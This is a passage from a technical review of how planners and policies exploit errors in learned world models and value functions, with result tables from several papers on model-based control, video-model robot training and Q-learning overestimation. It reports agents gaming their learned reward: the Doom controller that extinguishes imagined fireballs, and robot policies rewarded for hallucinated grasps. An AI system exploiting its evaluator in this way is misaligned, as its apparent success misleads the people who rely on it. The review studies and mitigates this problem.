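| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
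| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost 8% or less, and two of them lost none. CEM appears in both groups, so any resistance it has to model errors depends on the model and the task.

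The scores tested were poor at separating failing plans from working ones before the plans were run. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training image scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. This makes sense because the planner has already searched for actions whose predicted outcome looks like the goal, so even a bad plan's predicted outcome looks like an ordinary success.

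### What went wrong on Wall

The researchers traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. DINO-WM predicts the agent's position as well as its image. In the recorded images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal because the validation data contained the same mistake. The model therefore predicted changes in position half as large as the real ones, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

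Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The same retraining on the original labels reached only 0.42 in a test on 50 problems, so the gain came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

Four of the seven bad combinations are on Wall, so one faulty dataset may explain much of the main result, but it can't explain why LeWM lost between 16% and 47% of its solved problems on Cube and Reacher.

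The experiment also shows why the damage comes late in the search. At round 10 on Wall, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. By round 20, that share had dropped to 44%. Early in the search, some candidates are much better than others, and the model's predictions reflect this. Later, the model predicts nearly perfect results for all the candidates, and more of the remaining difference in their predicted costs is error.

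The number of rounds may matter more than the number of candidates on some tasks, but not on all. On Wall, tripling the candidates in each round gave a success rate of 0.45, while doubling the rounds gave 0.28. On Cube, tripling the candidates gave 0.59, while doubling the rounds left success at 0.64.

### Repairing the planner

The simplest fix is to clip every action to the range in the training data. This raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. The share of lost problems on Cube didn't change, because the planner could still combine actions within that range into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On Wall, success was 0.56 when the search stopped early, at a round chosen on separate problems, and 0.61 with a penalty on disagreement among five world models.

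The round-trip check reached 0.76 on Wall, compared with 0.82 for corrected labels, a difference small enough to be chance. The check uses a second, small network to estimate the actions that lead from one latent state to the next. If a plan's moves add up to 8 units to the right but the predicted states look like the result of moving 4, the check penalizes the plan for the mismatch. Scores based on the prediction alone can't detect this because they don't compare the prediction with the actions.

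Each prediction of these world models covers five moves, so the network has to estimate the sum of the moves. Moves of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and moves of 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 end in the same place, so it is impossible to tell from the states before and after which moves the agent made. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variance in the sums, while a version that estimated the individual moves did no better than guessing their average. Planning with that version reached 0.64 on Wall.

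The check's network trains in 15 minutes or less on Wall and Cube, and adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. But the check lowered success in five of the six combinations that had lost few problems to begin with, because the penalty changes which plan is chosen even when it isn't needed. The largest drop was with JEPA-WM on PushT, from 0.67 to 0.52. The check also suits tasks where moves simply add up, unlike Reacher, a jointed arm driven by torques, where success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41.

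The planner also optimises against the second network, so it can exploit that network's mistakes too. On Wall, even with the check, the final plan failed on 10% of the problems the planner had solved earlier. Boney and colleagues recognised the same difficulty for any network used to check a model, although they argued that a denoising autoencoder would avoid it.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) also adds a second check to the predicted cost. In its example on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, CEM got the predicted cost down to 4.40, below the expert's 4.75, with actions up to 2.32 times as large as the expert's. The paper's planner, LEAP, uses another network to read the final positions from the predicted latent state, and requires those to match the goal too. Over four tasks, mean success was 77.5% for CEM and 94.8% for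 LEAP.

However, most of that gain came from two other features of LEAP. It uses gradients, and it starts its search from a plan proposed by a network trained on recorded behaviour. In a smaller comparison, a planner with both features reached 91.0% with the original cost alone and 96.5% with the second cost added, while CEM reached 77.0%. On PushT, where the example came from, LEAP beat CEM by only two points.

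### Retraining the world model

An engineer can also leave the planner unchanged and retrain the model on the kind of input that the planner finds. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compares two ways to do this. One is the adversarial training on slightly altered recordings described earlier. The other, *online world modelling*, uses a gradient-based planner to find actions to get from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end. It then runs those actions in the simulator and trains the model on what happened.

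The table gives success rates in percent for planning with Adam, first with a single plan and then with replanning.

| World model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | 54 / 76 | 24 / 68 | 10 / 80 |
| After online retraining | 52 / 76 | 14 / 88 | 18 / 80 |
| After adversarial retraining | 82 / 92 | 70 / 94 | 34 / 94 |

Adversarial retraining helped in every case. With replanning, it raised gradient search to 92, 90 and 82, which matched or beat CEM on the original model, in less than a tenth of the time. Online retraining helped Adam much less, which is surprising because it uses the planner's actual mistakes. But on PushT, where the original model made larger errors on planned trajectories than on expert ones, both kinds of retraining reversed that. The smaller errors may have brought so little extra success because a retrained model can still have errors elsewhere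 for the next search to find.

In the researchers' tests, CEM scored 32% on Wall with a single plan on the original model, although DINO-WM's developers had reported 74%. Adversarial retraining left the score at 30%, while online retraining raised it to 54%. The faulty position labels might explain why only online retraining helped. Adversarial training alters the inputs but keeps the recorded outcomes as targets, so any wrong positions stay in the data, while online retraining takes its outcomes from the simulator.

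### Replanning and short searches

A planner that carries out only part of its plan, then observes the new state and replans, can correct some of its mistakes. The gains from replanning in the table are large. With the original model on Wall, replanning raised Adam's score from 10% to 80%.

For CEM, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* reports success rates with replanning of 0.88 on Wall, 0.70 on Cube and 0.85 on TwoRoom, compared with 0.39, 0.64 and 0.77 for a single 30-round search. Replanning explains only part of the gain on Wall, because the standard procedure there also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. The first 10-round plan solved 0.54 of the problems, and a second attempt brought the total to 0.88. Adding the round-trip check to replanning made almost no difference on Wall (0.89) or TwoRoom (0.87), but raised success on Cube to 0.81.

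Replanning also depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can walk back, but if a reactor exceeds its pressure limit, replanning may be too late.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found little sign of exploitation in a planner that searches very little and replans after every action. The planner takes five plans from a trained policy, improves each with a single gradient step and carries out the first action of the best one. With a three-step horizon, it needs 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for the MPPI planner it replaces. On Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright, the difference between predicted and actual returns was small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon and the replanning are probably responsible.

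One gradient step from a competent policy can't take a plan far from familiar behaviour, so we can learn little from this result about longer searches. When Spieler and Behnke increased the number of gradient steps or the horizon, performance fell on some tasks, and they suspect model errors caused the drop.

### When more search would help

Some plans fail because the search was too weak, and others because the model overrated a bad plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart using tasks with a known solution. It compares the model's predicted cost for that solution with the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried. If the known solution's cost is lower than all the others, the model scored it correctly as the best plan and the search missed it. Otherwise, the model overrated a bad plan.

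On PushT, DINO-WM with CEM failed 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of those failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates that Jia and colleagues had recorded. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, by contrast, CEM had found at least one plan that the model rated as highly as the known solution or higher in all 67 failures. The cost formula itself was sound. It separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, when applied to images of what the robot actually reached, but it scored only 0.54 on the predicted outcomes.

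They then made CEM's search four times larger. With DINO-WM, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld the predicted cost fell on 108 of 112 tasks, yet successes went from 45 to 43. (With JEPA-WM they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

As with the optimizer's curse, the size of the errors should matter far more than the size of the search. If the planner picks from a fixed list of N plans, and the model's errors have a typical size σ and are independent of the true costs, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. Going from 9,000 plans to 36,000 raises this limit from about 8.5σ to only 9.2σ. CEM doesn't use a fixed list, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for it.

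To check that model error was responsible, Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner the same and degraded only the model, by storing its parameters with less precision. At full precision, DINO-WM overrated a bad plan in 22% of its failures on a set of 32 tasks. That share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

A planner can do better by ignoring a model that overrates plans this badly. For each Metaworld task, Jia and colleagues looked up the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end matched it best. Using the model to choose among them solved at most 87 of 168 new tasks, while averaging all 30 without it solved 127. However, much of this advantage came from placing the robot's hand correctly, and the look-up had used the hand's goal position.

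Jia and colleagues also tested Wall. In 19 of 25 failures, a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best plan, so the search had missed a solution that the model scored as better. This can be consistent with the finding that longer searches go wrong on Wall, because the model may give a failing plan a lower cost than the rough solution CEM found earlier, and a precise route through the door a lower cost than either. The set-ups also differed, and CEM solved 61% of the problems in one study and 39% in the other.

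### Failures with a perfect model

A planner can fail even if its model makes no mistakes. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that came closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions would have made almost no difference at that distance.

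The score is at fault because getting closer to the target isn't always progress. A robot arm, for example, may have to move away from an object before it can grasp it. For distant goals, planning with the learned model succeeded in 23% of episodes with a single plan and 30% with replanning. Planning as far ahead as the goal raised that to 47%, even though model errors have more room to grow over a longer plan. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert raised it to 76%.

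*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar case with LeWM on TwoRoom. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three trained versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals.

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found another cause. Their planner judged each plan by its final predicted state, but carried out only the first part before replanning. A plan that waits and then moves quickly at the end can score well under this rule, but a controller that always replans before the end may never make the quick movement. The problem went away in PushT and TwoRoom when they scored the state at the point where the controller stops. This wasn't enough for a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant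 door, where the best planner of this type reached 26.5% and a method that steered through intermediate waypoints reached between 78.8% and 92.7%.

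## What happens when a policy is trained inside a learned model?

A planner starts each search from scratch, but when a policy is trained inside the model, the results of the search accumulate. Each update changes the policy's parameters slightly to raise the predicted return, and the next update starts from the changed policy. If the robot in the divided room earns imagined reward by driving at the wall, thousands of updates will make it do so more often, and nothing inside the model will correct this behavior.

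The policy also moves away from the model's training data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a world model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

In one respect, a policy should be less likely than a planner to exploit model errors. It is trained to maximize reward from many starting states, so an error that helps in only one rollout has little effect on its parameters, and the dangerous errors are those it can exploit repeatedly.

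### The Doom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported an early case. Its agent plays a small part of the video game Doom, in which it must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the agent dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, a shorter version of their paper *World Models*, describes the search, which resembles the cross-entropy method but varies the controller's parameters instead of a plan. In each round, 64 controllers played 16 imagined games each, so after ten rounds they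 had played 10,240 games, more than the model had learned from.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some imagined games. When a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the model's hidden state. This access, like letting a player read the game engine's memory, makes it easier to find movements that cause the model to make errors. The case is still a standard example, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

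Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The model predicts a mixture of possible next states, such as one where a monster fires and one where it doesn't, and the program draws one at each step. A *temperature* controls how random the draw is. In the usual scheme, the program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives a monster a 5% chance of firing, a temperature of 1 leaves that at 5%, a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 7%, and a temperature of 0.1 lowers it to less than one in a trillion.

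Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| (random play) | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the imagined score was almost eleven times the real one, and the controller did slightly worse than random play. That gap is not purely the result of model exploitation, because the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Nearly every controller therefore gets a perfect score, and the search has little basis for choosing among them. The extinguished fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation, because the agent's own movements caused that error.

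Added randomness helps with both problems. It brings the fireballs back, so the agent has something to learn from. It also makes tricks unreliable, because a movement that depends on the model's exact state stops working when the next state is partly random. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, although its scores in the real game varied less.

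The imagined score falls steadily as the temperature rises, so an engineer using it to choose the temperature would have picked 0.10, the worst setting. Only games in the real environment showed that 1.15 was best.

One round of data was enough for this game because random play covers most of it. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the whole process, as PILCO does.

### Training against several models

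Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues had already used such a loop on simulated bodies that swim, hop and run in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018). They found it was unstable when both the model and the policy were neural networks. On Swimmer, with a single model, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

This looks like overfitting, although Kurutach and colleagues took the usual precaution of stopping model training when the error on held-out data stopped improving. They report that checking the policy from held-out starting states was not enough either, because the same model still scored the policy and tended to make the same errors.

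ME-TRPO trains an ensemble of models on the same data. At each step of an imagined rollout, it picks one model at random to predict the next state, so a policy that relies on one model's error will probably meet a different model at the next step. After every five updates, it also checks the policy in each model, and it ends the round if repeated checks show improvement in fewer than 70% of the models. The policy then collects more real data, usually 3,000 steps, and the models train again.

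ME-TRPO performed better as its ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the harder simulated robots. It matched methods that learn without a model while using about a hundredth of the data.

How the method combines the models also matters. When Kurutach and colleagues used the average or median of the five predictions instead of picking one at random, the policy still overfitted, and its performance on HalfCheetah fell late in training. An average still acts as a single model, which the policy can learn to exploit. Switching between models at random adds noise mainly where they disagree, whereas raising the temperature in the Doom model makes every prediction noisier, including the accurate ones.

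Kurutach and colleagues also tried ending each round according to the policy's real performance. This was not the best rule because it stopped training too early, so the policy explored too little and the model learned from poorer data. In online learning, a little exploitation of model errors can therefore be useful, because an overconfident policy collects the data that the model is missing.

### Short rollouts from real states

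ME-TRPO's rollouts started at the beginning of the task and ran for its full length, which was only 100 or 200 steps. The standard versions of these tasks last 1,000 steps, which gives errors much longer to grow.

Janner and colleagues made the length of the rollout independent of the length of the task. Their method, MBPO, picks a state at random from the real recordings, runs the current policy from there for a few steps in the model, and adds the result to the training data. They call this a *branched rollout*. The policy can learn the 800th step of a task by starting from a recording of the 799th, without simulating the earlier steps. It learns from a very large number of these short rollouts, and a critic estimates the reward that comes after each one ends.

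Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first theoretical bound implies that the best rollout length is zero, because it assumes that the model's error grows very fast as the policy changes. When they used the slower growth they had measured, short rollouts became worthwhile.

On Ant, a four-legged body, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that the same algorithm without a model reached in 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping them at 1 step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and at 500 steps the policy failed to learn effectively.

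Janner and colleagues then tested directly for model exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment and comparing the returns. The returns were highly correlated, which suggested that a policy trained on short rollouts may not exploit the model at all. On the other tasks, the model's returns tended to be lower than the real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher.

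This result is hard to credit to short rollouts alone, because MBPO also uses an ensemble of models, switches between them at random, and keeps collecting real data throughout training. The model therefore has recent data from a policy similar to the current one. The comparison of returns doesn't separate these effects. The failure at 500 steps is better evidence that short rollouts help, since only the length changed, but it could have come from useless training data or from a policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors.

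### Robot policies trained on generated video

Recent work applies the same idea to much larger models. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate human demonstrations, so it has little experience of recovering from its own mistakes. Practice would help, but on a physical robot it is slow and can break things. The policy can instead practice in a world model, here a video generator that responds to the robot's actions.

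*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains policies inside a learned video model. The policy outputs eight movements, the video model generates the next eight frames, and the two alternate until the attempt ends. A separate classifier then assigns the video a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The video model first learned from a large collection of robot recordings, most of them successes, so it was bad at simulating failures. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained it on attempts by the policy itself. In a simulated benchmark with four tasks, 128 such attempts raised the average success rate from 33.6% to 47.1%, and 1,280 raised it to 57.6%. The best alternative they tested reached 37.3% and 42.4% with the same data. On a physical robot that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%, although that is only five more successes in 30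 trials.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of training goes wrong. In one example, the video shows the robot grasping an object, but the grasp fails when the real robot makes the same movements. The paper calls such a mismatch a *hallucination*. The classifier rewards the imagined grasp, and the policy learns the movements that produce it.

Both papers train with GRPO, which can give a single false success a large weight. GRPO runs a group of attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth is a hallucinated success, the false success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. WMPO also discards any group in which all attempts have the same outcome, so on a task where the policy almost never succeeds,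 many groups may stay in the training data only because of a hallucination.

Jiang and colleagues compared methods on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of ten simulated tabletop tasks. Each policy started from one demonstration per task, and each method could use 2,500 real attempts per set. "Real" data here comes from the benchmark's simulator rather than from generated video. The table gives success rates in percent.

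| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO on the real attempts | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Even WMPO, which takes no special precautions against false successes, beat training directly on the real attempts. When real data is scarce, an imperfect model can be worth using because it generates more data to train on. But WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, where the video model has to generate the most frames from its own output.

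WoVR also improved the policy on physical robots. In 90 trials per robot, the success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a noisier one, compared with 64.5% and 18.9% for WMPO. In LIBERO, a policy that started from the full set of demonstrations had less room to improve, and WoVR raised its average success rate from 88.1% to 96.0%.

### Which of WoVR's measures helped?

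WoVR differs from WMPO in three main ways. Its video model is more stable over long rollouts. Some of its rollouts start shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail. And partway through training, the improved policy collects new real data, which the engineers use to update the video model.

Jiang and colleagues tested the second and third measures by removing them on two of the four sets of tasks. The table includes WMPO's results on the same sets for comparison.

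| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| WoVR without the update, 1,500 attempts | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| WoVR without the update, 2,500 attempts | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| WoVR with all rollouts from the start | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Full WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

The update helped mainly because it gave the model data from the states the improved policy visits. Full WoVR used 1,500 attempts by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one. Replacing those 1,000 with more attempts by the original policy lowered the score by 5 points, although the amount of data was the same. That version scored only 1.7 points higher than one with no extra data.

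The training curves fit this explanation. Before the update, the success rate inside the video model could keep rising while the real success rate lagged behind. A single update brought the two closer together, whereas MBPO retrains its model throughout.

Starting rollouts near critical moments added 2.8 points. This is similar to MBPO's branched rollouts. If a robot usually drops a piece of bread just before reaching the toaster, the rollout can start from a real recording of that moment, so the video model doesn't have to generate the whole approach. The engineers choose one starting time for each task, based on when the original policy usually starts to fail.

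Jiang and colleagues evaluated the more stable video model only on video quality. The model always receives the first real frame of the attempt along with the most recent frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. During training, they also add slight noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to handle errors in its own output. Removing the fixed first frame raised a standard measure of video error from 73.5 to 123.5 over 512 frames. Removing the noise raised it only to 77.3, and over 256 frames the error was slightly lower without the noise.

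The comparison with WMPO suggests that better video helped the policy here, though it doesn't guarantee a better policy in general. With 2,500 attempts by the original policy and no update, WoVR still beat WMPO by about 11 points. The choice of starting points probably explains only about 3 of those points. Much of the rest may come from the video model, which is also roughly four times as large as WMPO's. None of these tests covered the long tasks, where hallucinations should do the most damage.

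### Discounting doubtful rollouts

Updating the model takes new attempts by the robot. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead try to recognise hallucinations and give them less reward. They have the video model predict what happened in recorded attempts, then compare its frames with the real ones for appearance, depth, motion and image quality. A second network learns to estimate the resulting mismatch score H, from 0 to 1, without access to the real frames. During policy training, the reward R for each eight-frame segment becomes

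(1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success earns 0.85 instead of 1.

The detector agreed well with people. On 50 segments, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated, it scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A score based only on image quality reached 0.31, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

The effect on the policy was smaller. Chen and colleagues trained every method for 200 steps on three sets of LIBERO tasks, without updating the video model. The average success rate was 48.7% for imitation, 56.8% for WMPO, 60.9% for WoVR without its update and 63.7% for HaWMPO. Adding the detector raised HaWMPO's success rate by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal. Raising α to 1 turned the loss on Goal into a gain of 2.2, but discovering this required tests in the real environment, as with the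 temperature in Doom. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 29 for WoVR and 27 for imitation, but differences this small could be due to chance.

These figures are not comparable with those in the WoVR paper. On Object, Chen and colleagues measured 49.6% for WoVR without the update, while Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2% or more. The training set-up evidently matters more here than the detector.

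GRPO's reward rescaling may also explain why the discount has a limited effect. If a doubtful success is the only success in its group, its weight is about +2.6 whether the reward is 1 or 0.85, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount. The discount helps only when the group also contains a more believable success. If the policy should have succeeded but the video model wrongly shows a failure, the reward is 0 and the discount can't raise it. As with the round-trip check, the policy can also exploit the detector's own mistakes.

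### Repairing the model with preferences

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) corrects the model itself without any new attempts by the robot. People judge which of two imagined transitions is more realistic, because almost anyone can tell that objects don't pass through walls, while few people can demonstrate how to control an unfamiliar robot.

The wording of the question is important. In one example, one route reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall, and the other takes seven steps around it. Someone asked which route is *better* might choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error, whereas asking which is more *realistic* should lead them to choose the longer one.

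The method uses the model's own probabilities to predict the answer. For a single transition, the predicted chance that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B is

P(A preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each outcome. If the model gives 0.8 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping, it predicts that people will find passing through more realistic 80% of the time. When the answers disagree, training shifts probability from the first outcome to the second.

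Such an answer carries much less information than a recorded transition. A model learned from scratch needed about a million answers to match or beat the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The method is more practical for repairing an existing model, because the questions can focus mainly on states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of small mazes on 500 transitions per ensemble member, then used 1,600 answers to correct them. In 10 × 10 mazes, targeted questions raised the share of transitions predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for questions spread evenly over all states. In 20 × 20 mazes, the difference was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2%.

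Targeting also reduced the risk of damaging parts of the model that already worked. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 answers to untargeted questions increased the model's error, while the same number of answers to targeted questions cut it by about a third.

A program that knew the true rules gave all of these answers, so the method has not been tested with human mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the repaired model's accuracy and remaining uncertainty, but did not train a policy in it to see whether the policy would still find errors to exploit. At 97.2% accuracy, the model still gets almost 3% of transitions wrong, and the targeted questions are likely to miss any error that the whole ensemble shares.

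## Why do learned value functions overrate untried actions?

An agent without a world model takes the action with the highest Q, the critic's estimate of the return. Like a world model's predictions, these estimates contain errors, and picking the highest one favours actions that the critic overrates. In Q-learning this also happens during training, because every update uses the Q of the best-rated action in the next state to compute its target, so the critic's errors enter the targets it learns from.

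### The maximum in the Q-learning target

The target in Q-learning is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best-rated next action. If the estimates in s′ have random errors, the highest of them is too high on average, as in the optimizer's curse. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz calculated the size of this *maximisation bias* in 1993. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, restate their result. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, a target is too high by up to

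γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of actions. The bias reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good.

For a game with 18 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is about 0.089 per target. The next update starts from the inflated value and adds its own bias. If every state has errors of this kind, the total can reach 0.089/(1 − 0.99), or about 8.9.

The errors don't have to be random to cause overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate polynomial for each of ten actions, using exact values at a few sampled states. All ten actions had the same true value, but each polynomial used a different set of samples, so the curves disagreed between samples. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. More flexible polynomials matched every sample exactly but overestimated more, because they were less accurate between samples.

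In practice the bias varies between states and actions, so it can change which action looks best. Bootstrapping then spreads these errors in relative value to earlier states.

### Using a second estimate

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two critics on different experiences. To compute a target for the first critic, it picks the action that the first critic rates highest but uses the second critic's value for that action. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and the first critic rates them 0.3 and −0.2. Ordinary Q-learning would use 0.3. If the second critic's errors are independent of the first's and average zero, its value for the chosen action is right on average, because those errors didn't affect the choice.

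Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted double Q-learning to DQN, a Q-learning program that plays Atari video games from the screen image. Their version, *Double DQN*, needs no extra network because DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to hold the training targets steady. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the older copy. To measure overestimation, they had each trained agent play and compared its predicted values with the discounted rewards it then collected.

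"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" reports that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's score fell as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

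Replacing DQN with Double DQN raised the score in Double Dunk from 17% to 397% but lowered it in Centipede from 63% to 21%. Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games. DQN played Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimated its returns.

An older copy of a network shares most of its errors, so it makes a poor second estimate. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. They instead trained two Q-functions, as in the original double Q-learning, with most of the network shared between them. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and beat Double DQN's score in 47.

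Separating the two Q-functions more fully reduced overestimation further but didn't improve play. With entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN in the combined score fell from 31% to 23%. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each separate network its own half of the data, leaving each with less to learn from, overestimation dropped again and performance became much worse. An accurate average value is evidently only part of what makes a critic useful, and some ways of achieving it make the critic worse in other respects.

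### When an actor replaces the maximum

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that overestimation bias also arises when an actor network chooses the actions, even though the target then contains no explicit maximum.

The argument compares two small updates to the same actor. One follows the critic's gradient and produces the actor that the critic rates higher. The other follows the gradient of the true value, which nobody knows in practice, and produces the actor that is really better. So if, on average, the critic doesn't underrate the second actor, it can't underrate the first and will usually overrate it. Each update may add only a little overestimation, but the next one starts from the inflated values.

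"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on the simulated bodies Hopper and Walker2d, and found that the critic's average estimate was clearly higher than the policy's average return. Double DQN's fix barely reduced this overestimation, because the actor changes slowly and so the current network and its older copy are nearly the same. Training two critics separately, each with its own actor, reduced the overestimation more but did not eliminate it.

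Their method, TD3, therefore takes the lower of two critics' values:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

This target can never be higher than the one Q₁ alone would give, but it can easily be too low. If both critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the lower value averages about 0.56σ below the truth, so the underestimate is larger where the estimates are less certain. Fujimoto and colleagues accept these underestimates because an actor avoids underrated actions, which makes the low values less likely to spread.

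Taking the minimum of two critics' values only removes errors that the critics don't share. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that TD3, unlike double Q-learning, trains both critics on the same batches of data and towards the same target. If both critics overrate an action by 5, the lower value is still 5 too high.

### Actions missing from the data

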